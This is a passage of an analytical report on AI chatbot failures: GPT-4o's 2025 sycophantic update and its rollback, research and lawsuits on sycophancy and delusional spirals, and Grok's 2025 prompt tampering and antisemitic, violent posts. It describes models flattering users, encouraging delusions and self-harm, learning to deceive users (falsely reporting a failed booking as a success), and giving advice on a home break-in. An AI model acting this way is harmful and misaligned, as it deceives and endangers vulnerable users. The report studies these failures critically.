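The offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. This omission was strange because OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec instructed models not to be sycophantic. It also had researchers working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

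By OpenAI's account, the testers who talked to the model before release did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI counted only what testers wrote in their formal reports. But if the employees are right, the people who decided to release HH had heard, or could easily have heard, a fairly exact description of the fault.

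OpenAI presented the decision as a choice between good test results and the "subjective flags" of a few expert testers. It went with the test results and later admitted that this was wrong. Willison considered it the company's biggest mistake. The testers were better placed than the users to spot the problem. A user told that their business plan is brilliant may click the thumbs-up because they believe it. The same choice would have been reasonable for many software products, where a designer's dislike of a new layout shouldn't outweigh the preferences of thousands of users.

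There had been other warnings. In August 2024, OpenAI announced a GPT-4o update that users tended to prefer, but admitted that it could not yet say exactly how the answers differed. In March 2025, Altman and other executives received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Deepa Gupta's complaint about Sydney had apparently gone no further than a support forum, but Altman asked colleagues to look into these emails. Even so, OpenAI was searching conversations for things like fraud and foreign influence operations, and not yet for signs of distress.

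Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by four former US government technologists, also cites OpenAI's shrinking safety staff and a *Financial Times* report, published two weeks before the update, that the company had cut the time and resources for safety testing. These cuts may reflect the company's priorities, but it is harder to see how they caused this failure. None of the existing tests measured sycophancy, so more time for them would not have helped, and the testers noticed the problem anyway.

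### Earlier research on sycophancy

Researchers had predicted this kind of failure years earlier. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra warned that training on human approval might produce "sycophant" models, which single-mindedly pursue that approval. In 2022 Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy as part of the research on model-written evaluations that Evan Hubinger later cited when discussing Sydney.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, then tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for sycophancy. They asked the assistants to comment on poems, arguments and mathematical solutions. The assistants gave more positive comments when told that the user had written or liked the text. The researchers also responded to answers by saying they didn't think the answer was right and asking whether the assistant was sure. Claude 1.3, an early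 Anthropic model, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

To find out why, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data and had GPT-4 label each pair for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected people's choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, although people also favored truthful answers. When the researchers optimized answers more strongly to score well on the preference model behind Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. The study gave OpenAI good reason to test any new training signal based on approval, but it did not imply that every such signal would cause problems.

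The tests were available. Georgetown Law lists two public sets, one from Anthropic and one from Sharma and colleagues. The second included the test with poems and arguments, which is quite close to asking for an opinion on a business plan. That test would probably have revealed a change as crude as the one in HH.

The closest warning came in November 2024, when Williams, Carroll and colleagues published *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, alternating between new conversations and training. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence to do so. In another setting, where a flight-booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

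The researchers then changed the simulated users so that only a minority would reward harmful encouragement. Even when that minority was 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them from details of their background and gave them that encouragement, while it gave everyone else proper advice. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the bad behavior. When the researchers used another model to filter problematic conversations out of the training data, the manipulation sometimes became subtler.

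These simulations exaggerate the danger in some respects. The researchers designed the vulnerable users to reward bad answers, and a real company would train on much more varied ratings alongside other signals. But the trained models often did no worse than the original on existing sycophancy tests, including one from Sharma and colleagues. So a sycophancy test might well have caught HH, which flattered people indiscriminately, but missed a model that flattered only those most likely to believe it.

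### The promised changes

OpenAI said on May 2 that it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests. It would treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as possible reasons to block a launch, and take testers' impressions more seriously. Some updates would first go to volunteers in an "alpha" phase. The company also promised to check more carefully whether its models followed the Model Spec, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In its earlier post, it had promised to let users choose between personalities and to give more weight to their long-term satisfaction.

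The sycophancy tests are the easiest of these to confirm. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports an offline sycophancy score of 0.052 for the standard GPT-5 model, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users, so OpenAI was now measuring sycophancy in live use, whereas its April tests had not covered it at all. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training, which resembles Shapira and colleagues' remedy of subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with the user. If the same grader supplied both the training signal and the test results, the improvement may be somewhat smaller than it looks.

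Neither the safety chapter of OpenAI's later *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) nor OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the default ChatGPT models released that August, has a section on sycophancy. OpenAI may still run the tests, but outsiders can no longer compare scores from one default model to the next. The company has added other tests, though. The GPT-5.6 card reports results for emotional reliance, which was not part of the release process in April 2025. Since GPT-5.4, OpenAI has also estimated before release how often a model would produce disallowed content in response to messages resembling real traffic.

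The promise about blocking launches is harder to assess, because companies rarely announce products they decide not to release. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model after automated monitoring found an increase in flagged content. It did so less than a week after deployment, but the version had already reached users.

The August 2026 launch of GPT-5.6 Sol is a better test of OpenAI's commitment to block launches on the basis of indirect measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable responses fell from 0.967 for the previous default model to 0.901 for the new one, a statistically significant decline. OpenAI found no increase in undesirable responses in its online experiments and released the model, saying it would investigate the discrepancy.

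This is uncomfortably similar to the decision OpenAI had called wrong, but there were differences. The online experiments measured bad responses directly rather than just counting approving clicks, the simulated conversations were deliberately difficult, and the new model still scored better than the default model of a few months earlier. OpenAI may have weighed all this and decided sensibly, but the case suggests that a worse score in offline tests does not automatically stop a launch.

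OpenAI has kept part of its promise about communication. Its release notes now cover small changes, such as a March 2026 update that reduced teaser phrases like "You'll never believe". In February 2026 it also disclosed that it had shortened one model's thinking time in January and had accidentally reduced another setting. The notes list known limitations less consistently: OpenAI included them for a voice update in June 2025, but several later notes on changes to the default model's style describe only improvements. The notes through August 2026 mention no opt-in alpha phase, though users did get a choice of personalities.

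In July 2025, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for anyone independent to verify them. These gaps matter most for OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, because that promise concerns the reward signals the company blamed for the failure. Outsiders cannot see those weights, and the effect of the change depends on how OpenAI measures satisfaction. If it counts how often people return, the new measure might also have favored HH.

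## Sycophancy and its harms after the rollback

### The version OpenAI restored

The rollback ended the crudest flattery, but the late-March version that OpenAI restored, which employees called GG, was also sycophantic. OpenAI could have restored an earlier version, but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it chose GG to keep that update's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

Going back one more version might not have helped much. Altman had received the puzzling emails from users in March, and OpenAI announced GG only on March 27, so at least some of the writers had probably been using an older version. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the emails drew the company's attention to "new behaviour we hadn't seen before". Hill and Valentino-DeVries trace this behavior to a series of updates in early 2025 that made the chatbot act more like a friend and increased its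 use.

OpenAI also adjusted the restored model's system prompt. It later conceded in the GPT-5 system card that system prompts have "a more limited impact" than post-training. OpenAI used post-training to reduce sycophancy in GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default on August 7. In the about 100 days between the rollback and that launch, hundreds of millions of people used a chatbot that was probably still sycophantic, though less so than the version withdrawn in April.

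### Harms on record

The *New York Times* found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. ChatGPT told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet, and advised him to contact national security agencies. It told Eugene Torres, a New York accountant with no history of mental illness, that he was living in a simulated reality. He followed its advice to take more ketamine and cut off his family.

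The best-known case is Adam Raine, a California teenager who began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family, and its last messages helped him with the method. These conversations began weeks before the faulty April update, so withdrawing that update could not have fixed whatever was wrong with them.

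In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that using chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The researchers labeled the messages with a language model and checked a sample by hand. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages contained markers of sycophancy, and in about 21% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. If a user admitted to thinking about violence, the reply was encouraging about one time in three. One of the 19 people died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

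The researchers were looking for people who had been harmed, and they left out logs without signs of delusion, so the study had no comparison group. The 80% figure might be almost as high in long, personal conversations that ended well. Moore and colleagues also found that conversations went on much longer after messages expressing romantic interest or affection, but such messages could be a cause or a result of heavy use.

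The same difficulty affects an earlier study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 others for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used ChatGPT more.

What ChatGPT wrote is therefore much more certain than whether it caused a particular death or delusion. With 800 million weekly users, many people would have had a crisis while using it even if it had always answered well. But ChatGPT still failed in the Raine transcripts when it discouraged a suicidal teenager from confiding in his family, whatever would have happened otherwise.

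### The lawsuits in late 2026

Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. The company then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Microsoft had also traced much of the trouble with Sydney to long conversations. In November, two legal groups filed seven more suits alleging dependency, delusions and suicides. In December, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs".

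By December 1, 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman of the San Francisco Superior Court was overseeing 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Most make claims of negligence, wrongful death and strict product liability against OpenAI. Under strict product liability, the families could win by proving that ChatGPT was defective, without proving that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which product liability law doesn't cover. The families reply that the company designed the chatbot to favor emotional intimacy over safety, and that this is a defect.

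Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that these eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. The states also cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them engaged. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes the company's reply that "no system can be perfect" and that it already offers parental controls, break reminders and models with protections for younger users.

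These are all allegations, and not all of them concern GPT-4o. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026, two months after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. His father's suit alleges that the chatbot took on the role of a philosophy mentor, offered him dark existential ideas unprompted and romanticized death. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*) that the chatbot led his son to believe that a person of his character was bound to suffer. If the allegations are true, a later model also failed a vulnerable user, in a way a test for flattery might not detect.

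### What OpenAI measured in later models

In OpenAI's early live tests, sycophancy was at least 69% less common in GPT-5 than in the latest GPT-4o, so GPT-4o still had much room for improvement months after the rollback. In offline tests, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering did slightly better than the standard one, scoring 0.040 against 0.052. But OpenAI gave no score for the April version or for GG, so its figures can't show how much the rollback itself reduced sycophancy.

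An average like this can hide the conversations that matter most. OpenAI based its live figures on a random sample of responses, and it later estimated that about 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A sample of 10,000 would contain about one of those, so the average could fall by 69% even if the chatbot still encouraged every delusion.

OpenAI had admitted in the system card that emotional dependency and mental distress were hard to measure, partly because they seemed rare. It published its first detailed figures that October, after updating GPT-5 with advice from more than 170 clinicians. The table gives the main results from *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

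| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Fall in undesired responses in live use since August | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall compared with GPT-4o on hard cases, judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Automated test of hard cases, August GPT-5 | 27% acceptable | 77% acceptable | 50% acceptable |
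| Same test, October GPT-5 | 92% acceptable | 91% acceptable | 97% acceptable |

Of 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. These people showed possible signs of a problem, whether or not ChatGPT contributed to it. Some are counted in more than one category, and some are false alarms, which are hard to avoid when looking for something so rare.

The score of 27% belongs to the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI released on August 15, eight days after it published the low sycophancy scores for the launch version. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built the new tests around cases its existing models handled badly, so low scores on them were partly by design and don't mean that GPT-5 failed in most ordinary conversations about mental health. OpenAI had also said that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental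 health emergencies. Still, the company had launched a model trained against sycophancy before running a test that would have revealed these failures.

The later improvement looks larger on the automated test than in clinicians' ratings. Undesired answers about psychosis and mania fell from 73% to 8% on the automated test, while clinicians found 39% fewer than with GPT-4o. The two comparisons used different baselines, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. But we would also expect this gap if OpenAI had trained the model to satisfy its own automated grader more than the experts. I would put more weight on the clinicians' figures, which still show a substantial improvement.

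### Why a low rate can still matter

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple mathematical model to study how much sycophancy it takes to mislead a rational person. The model's imaginary user starts out undecided about a true claim, such as that vaccines are safe. In each round she voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current belief. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 3/5 chance of pointing toward the truth, and tells her about one.

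In an impartial reply, the chatbot reports one of the two pieces of evidence at random. In a sycophantic reply, it reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, inventing it if necessary. She then updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, assuming the chatbot is impartial.

Each reply multiplies or divides her odds on the falsehood by 1.5, because 3/5 is 1.5 times 2/5. Being 99% sure means odds of 99 to 1, which she reaches once the replies supporting the falsehood outnumber the others by 12, since 1.5¹² is about 130. Chandra and colleagues called this a catastrophic delusional spiral if it happened within 100 rounds. They simulated 10,000 conversations at each of eleven levels of sycophancy, from none to total.

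The chance of such a spiral is below (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%, with an impartial chatbot and about half with one that is always sycophantic. The researchers found a significant increase even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, and a calculation from the same settings gives a chance of roughly 2% to 3% in that case. A few chance replies can make the user slightly more inclined to believe the falsehood. She then states it more often, which gives the chatbot more opportunities to confirm it.

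Chandra and colleagues tested two obvious remedies, and neither eliminated the spirals. They first stopped the chatbot from inventing evidence, but it could still mislead the user by choosing which true facts to mention. They then made the user suspect that the chatbot might be sycophantic and let her estimate how much. Spirals became rarer, but when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the rate began to fall because the user noticed the flattery and stopped trusting the replies.

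The April update was a bit like the most sycophantic chatbots in this model, since many users recognized its flattery within a weekend. A less sycophantic chatbot such as GG could be more dangerous to a wary user because it gives her less reason to be suspicious.

We cannot use the model to estimate how many people GPT-5 harms. OpenAI's score of 0.052 is a grade and doesn't mean that 5% of replies were sycophantic. The imaginary user hears only from the chatbot, whereas a real user can also ask a friend or a doctor. Spirals also become rarer at every level of sycophancy if the imaginary user starts out more confident of the truth. But some real users are less rational than she is and talk for far more than 100 rounds. The result is mainly a reason not to treat a low remaining rate of sycophancy as harmless, especially when, as Altman has pointed out, "0.1% of a billion users is still a million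 people".

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In August, some of the users who had pushed OpenAI to withdraw a sycophantic model in April pushed it to bring one back. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o for most users when it launched GPT-5. During the launch demonstration, it had asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy. Protests began within hours under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option for paying subscribers.

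*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described practical dependence, such as a creative business built around the model's habits. Many people also objected to having no choice. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are better evidence of why people protested than of how many users agreed with them.

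OpenAI (2026) later gave similar reasons for the restoration. Some subscribers had needed more time to move creative work to another model, and they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. That style is hard to separate from the sycophancy OpenAI was trying to correct. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, whom Chandra and colleagues cite, found in 2025 that training models to be warm and empathetic made them less reliable and more sycophantic. Restoring a chatbot's warmth may therefore bring back some of the flattery, even if the users who missed the warmth weren't asking for that.

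OpenAI tried to keep GPT-4o available while limiting the danger. In September it began switching sensitive or emotional conversations to a reasoning model or GPT-5, even when the user had chosen GPT-4o. This angered some of the people who had campaigned for the model's return.

OpenAI was also under commercial pressure. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. That month, Altman said that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could let ChatGPT be friendlier again.

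OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after two weeks' notice. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. That could still be around 800,000 people, and free users could no longer choose it. Many remaining users protested again.

In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from the whole campaign, August 2025 to March 2026, and classified them with a language model. Besides asking for continued access, people complained about changes in GPT-4o's behavior while it was still available and disputed that the newer models were adequate replacements. Wu searched only for the campaign's hashtag, so the study leaves out users who were glad the model was retired.

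Retiring GPT-4o ended ChatGPT users' exposure to it more thoroughly than the rollback had, but it also made the fault harder to study. Four days later OpenAI withdrew the version that let developers reproduce ChatGPT's GPT-4o, and the latest snapshot still available dated from November 2024. Outside researchers can therefore no longer run new tests on GG.

### Independent tests

A few groups had tested GPT-4o while it was still available. In October 2025 the nonprofit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems and gave more specific advice. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab involved, said GPT-5 still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI has called recognizing such risks a "difficult, long-term challenge". The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI also found that GPT-5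 did markedly better in simulated crises, though it still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 in more detail, both on the ChatGPT website and through the programming interface that developers use. They tested each model in both settings with 14 opening prompts about conspiracies, symptoms of mania or psychosis, and pseudoscience. This produced 56 conversations of 20 turns each, with Kimi K2, a Chinese language model, playing the user. Two research assistants graded every reply for four good behaviors, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help, and four bad ones, such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion, and rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

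On the website, GPT-4o's score for bad behavior was three times GPT-5's. In one conversation about vaccines, GPT-4o offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo about tampered vials, and then a fake official denial. Both models suggested outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so mostly near the start of a conversation, while GPT-5 did so more as it went on and the user got worse.

GPT-5 was still sycophantic, averaging nearly one point per reply, which could mean mild flattery almost every time or stronger flattery less often. It was also more likely to flatter the user than to disagree. This result is less reassuring than OpenAI's 0.052, though the two scales are not comparable and the conversations in this test were meant to be difficult.

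Through the programming interface, GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly as on the website, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat better than on the website. This may be partly because OpenAI switched sensitive conversations to another model, so some website replies credited to GPT-4o may not have come from it. If so, the true gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 was wider than in the website results.

Kirgis and colleagues also compared their early-October results for GPT-5, tested through the programming interface, with mid-August results from SpiralBench, an earlier benchmark by their co-author Sam Paech. In August, the model showed about ten times as much bad behavior as good. By October, the proportions had reversed. OpenAI's October 3 update is a likely reason, and if so, the comparison is independent evidence that the update had a substantial effect.

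These results come from a small number of conversations with a simulated user, and the two human graders agreed only moderately. The threefold difference on the website is large enough that GPT-5 was very probably an improvement. But Kirgis and colleagues tested no model later than GPT-5. Their scores are weak evidence about the models that have replaced it, because GPT-5's behavior had changed almost completely in two months.

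## Grok's repeated failures in 2025

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, misbehaved three times in 2025. Each time, xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions, a simpler cause than the training that OpenAI blamed for GPT-4o's flattery. xAI explained each failure and twice promised new safeguards, so Grok is a fair test of whether correcting one failure prevents the next. Most of the failures occurred on X (formerly Twitter), which Musk also owns and where anyone can tag the @grok account in a post and get a public reply.

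### The prompt changes of February and May

In February, X users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and read the reasoning it displayed. They found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to Fortune (2025), xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had changed the system prompt without asking anyone. Users were able to point out the change because xAI let them read Grok's instructions, and the company reversed it as soon as they did.

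Early on May 14, someone changed the prompt again. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about baseball, animals and taxes. Musk had promoted this unfounded claim. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes a user who asked about a pitcher's pay and got a reply that never mentioned baseball. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification". *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) quotes the company's admission that someone had bypassed its review process for prompt changes. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told 404 Media that if a hidden instruction was responsible, xAI had deployed it without enough testing.

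Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists the safeguards xAI then promised. The company would publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub and prevent employees from changing them without review. A team would watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed. These were sensible responses to an employee secretly editing the prompt, but they would do less about a bad instruction that the company had approved or one that reached Grok some other way.

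### The posts of July 8

In June, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence. Musk called the answer a "major fail" and said he was working on it. He also asked X users for "divisive facts" to train Grok on, and many of the replies were false. On July 4 he announced that Grok had improved significantly. *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* (Saeedy, 2025) reports that xAI published completely rewritten prompts two days later. They included an instruction not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if Grok could substantiate them.

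Warning signs appeared almost at once. Over that weekend, Grok told users that Jewish executives dominated the big film studios and that critics linked this to subversive themes in films. By the morning of July 8, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) had reported complaints about the new prompt.

Later that day Grok's posts became much worse. A troll account named Cindy Steinberg had called children killed in a Texas flood "future fascists". When a user asked Grok to identify the person in a screenshot, it gave that name and added "every damn time", an antisemitic catchphrase about Jewish surnames. Asked which historical figure could best deal with "anti-white hate", it chose Adolf Hitler and recommended camps. It also called itself MechaHitler, after a video game villain.

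Other users asked Grok how to break into the home of Will Stancil, a Minnesota attorney, and rape him. Grok gave them advice, including an estimate of when he would be asleep. Stancil told Saeedy there were hundreds of such posts. Users might have acted on Grok's advice, whereas Bing had no way to carry out its earlier threats against people.

xAI later published a timeline. The update it blamed went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. Staff noticed bad responses "on the morning of July 8", and the company disabled @grok at about 3:13 p.m. The update was therefore active for 16 hours, including at least three after staff had seen the problem. People could still use Grok privately. That evening xAI said it had begun to block hate speech before Grok posted it, and it removed the line about politically incorrect claims from the published prompt.

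### xAI's explanation

On July 12 xAI apologized for "the horrific behavior that many experienced" and switched the account back on. It blamed a change to the software that prepares Grok's input, which had reattached a set of old instructions, rather than the line it had removed on July 8. It described the fault as "independent of the underlying language model".

xAI said it had found the responsible lines through ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see what changes. One line told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the "tone, context and language" of a post and reflect them in its response. A third told it to reply "just like a human", keep the conversation engaging and avoid repeating what the post already said.

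Instructions like these can turn hostile input into hostile output fairly directly. When someone tags @grok, the model receives its instructions together with posts from the thread, and it writes a reply that fits them. Post-training normally pushes the reply toward politeness, even if the thread is unpleasant, but an instruction to match the tone pushes it to resemble the other posts. This may be harmless in a friendly thread. If people are sneering at Jewish surnames, though, the reply that best follows the instruction will mock those surnames too.

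The other lines probably made this worse. Telling Grok that it could offend people removed a reason for restraint, and a chatbot told to be engaging without repeating the previous post may write something more extreme than that post. Grok's reply then became part of the thread, which gave it a more extreme tone to match in its next reply. xAI said the instructions caused Grok to reinforce "any previously user-triggered leanings", including hate speech. Sydney had also reflected its users' tone, but there is no sign that Microsoft had instructed it to.

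Mirroring explains why the exchanges escalated better than it explains how some of them began. The Decoder reported that observers had found antisemitic replies that had no clear context or prompting. The Steinberg post was hostile to white people, not to Jews, so Grok added the antisemitism unless it came from something else in the thread. But screenshots can leave out earlier posts or hidden text, so some of the replies that seemed unprompted may have had a prompt that readers couldn't see.

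### Doubts about the explanation

Many critics doubted that a system prompt could have had such a large effect. Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who had worked at Twitter, thought a change in training was more likely. He told Engadget (*How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*) that relying on one prompt alone to keep Grok from Nazi rhetoric would be like attaching a plane's wings with duct tape. Willison (2025) quotes a similar objection from the programmer Ian Bicking, who said that a small edit to the prompt can't push other companies' models into Nazism.

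But both men were responding to the line about politically incorrect claims, before xAI had named the reattached instructions. An order to copy the tone of a hateful thread is a much more plausible cause than permission to make well-substantiated claims. Bicking also argued that even if the prompt did unlock the behavior, a model that a prompt can push this far has had weaker safety training than its competitors, and that argument still holds under xAI's explanation.

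The *New York Times* tested Grok on political questions and found, according to The Decoder's summary, that by July 11 xAI's updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of them. Its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. The prompt edits had a broad effect on Grok but did not give xAI full control over its answers.

Other critics suspected that xAI had changed the model itself. Cooper (2025) points to an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code and it also began to praise Hitler. Training the model in one narrow kind of bad behavior had apparently strengthened others. Cooper argues that training Grok to be "anti-woke" could have had the same effect, since a model learns to associate being offensive with being cruel and racist. This is possible, but nobody outside xAI has shown that the company trained the July version on Musk's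 "divisive facts" or anything similar.

xAI may also have already been running its next model, Grok 4, on X. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suspected a "soft launch" and expected that a real fix would require retraining, according to Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*. Read's *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* reports that before the worst posts, @grok had answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein as though it were Musk, and that Grok 4 turned out to be unusually attentive to Musk's opinions. This suggests that Grok 4 was already in use, but a model instructed to imitate people on X might also have written in Musk's voice by accident.

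A person who had worked closely with Grok models gave The Information, a technology news site, an account between these. This person said that the underlying model probably had no Nazi tendencies, but that the new version on X seemed to lack basic controls that developers usually add after pretraining. Futurism's summary of the report does not identify the source.

On July 12, the day of the apology, Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative (2025). He may have meant the general difficulty of giving Grok the politics he wanted, since he complained that it was hard to avoid both "woke" answers and MechaHitler. Even so, he was blaming what the model had learned just after xAI had told the public that the model was not at fault.

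Some evidence supports xAI's explanation. Users reported that the private version of Grok behaved normally, as one would expect if the fault lay in software used only for the public account. The reattached instructions also look old. They included sentences telling Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream media, and Saeedy quotes the same sentences from the prompt xAI published on May 16.

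Willison found, however, that the line about offending people did not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts. xAI may have stopped using the line before it began publishing prompts in May. In any case, anyone who checked GitHub on July 8 would have seen a different prompt from the one Grok was using. Publishing the prompts, one of the main safeguards from May, had therefore failed when it would have been useful.

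xAI could settle most of the dispute by publishing the record of which model and full prompt @grok used from July 4 to July 12, along with the results of its ablations. The most useful experiment would give that same model the threads from July 8, with and without the reattached lines. If the antisemitism appeared only with the lines, xAI would be right about the trigger. Researchers could then give the same lines and threads to other companies' models. If those models stayed polite, Bicking would be right that Grok's training had left it unusually easy to corrupt.

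xAI is probably right that the reattached lines triggered the worst posts, because the timing fits and the posts roughly match the instructions in those lines. But those lines don't explain the remarks about Jewish film executives, which Grok made before the update. The July 6 prompt, the model's training, or both had probably already made such remarks more likely.

### Grok 4 and the web searches

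xAI released Grok 4 late on July 9, while @grok was still suspended on X. Users soon found two odd faults. When they asked for its surname and nothing else, it consistently replied "Hitler", according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*. When they asked for its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes searched for Musk's. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, bought an account to check and reproduced this on his first attempt, with a question about whether it supported Israel or Palestine.

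xAI explained both on July 15. Grok 4 had no surname, so it searched the web and found the jokes about MechaHitler. When someone asked what it thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that it was built by xAI, and then looked for what the company or Musk had said. This time there was no bad instruction to delete. Grok 4's official system prompt did not tell it to consult Musk, The Decoder noted, and instead told it to look for sources representing all parties on contentious topics.

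The previous week's failure caused the surname fault. xAI had deleted the old instructions, but many web pages now connected Grok with Hitler, and Grok would find them if it searched for its own identity. Bing had similarly retrieved discussions of Sydney, and Sydney's conversations may also have influenced later models through their training data.

xAI dealt with both faults by adding instructions. Willison reproduces the new lines, which told Grok to form its views through independent analysis and not to trust outside sources about its own identity. xAI later added the words "even when asked" to a rule against searching in such cases, which suggests that the first wording hadn't been enough. The company also said it intended to correct the habit of consulting Musk in the model itself, The Decoder reported.

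Another exchange suggests that the July 8 instructions were not the only source of Grok's antisemitism. Tufekci's *‘Garbage in, garbage out’ behind AI’s Nazi meltdown* describes a user who asked the new Grok to name, in one word, the group primarily responsible for mass migration to the West. It answered "Jews". The question was meant to provoke a bad answer, and one answer doesn't tell us how often this happened. But the public account was probably still suspended at the time, so the instructions xAI blamed are unlikely to have been involved.

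### Sexualized images and later failures

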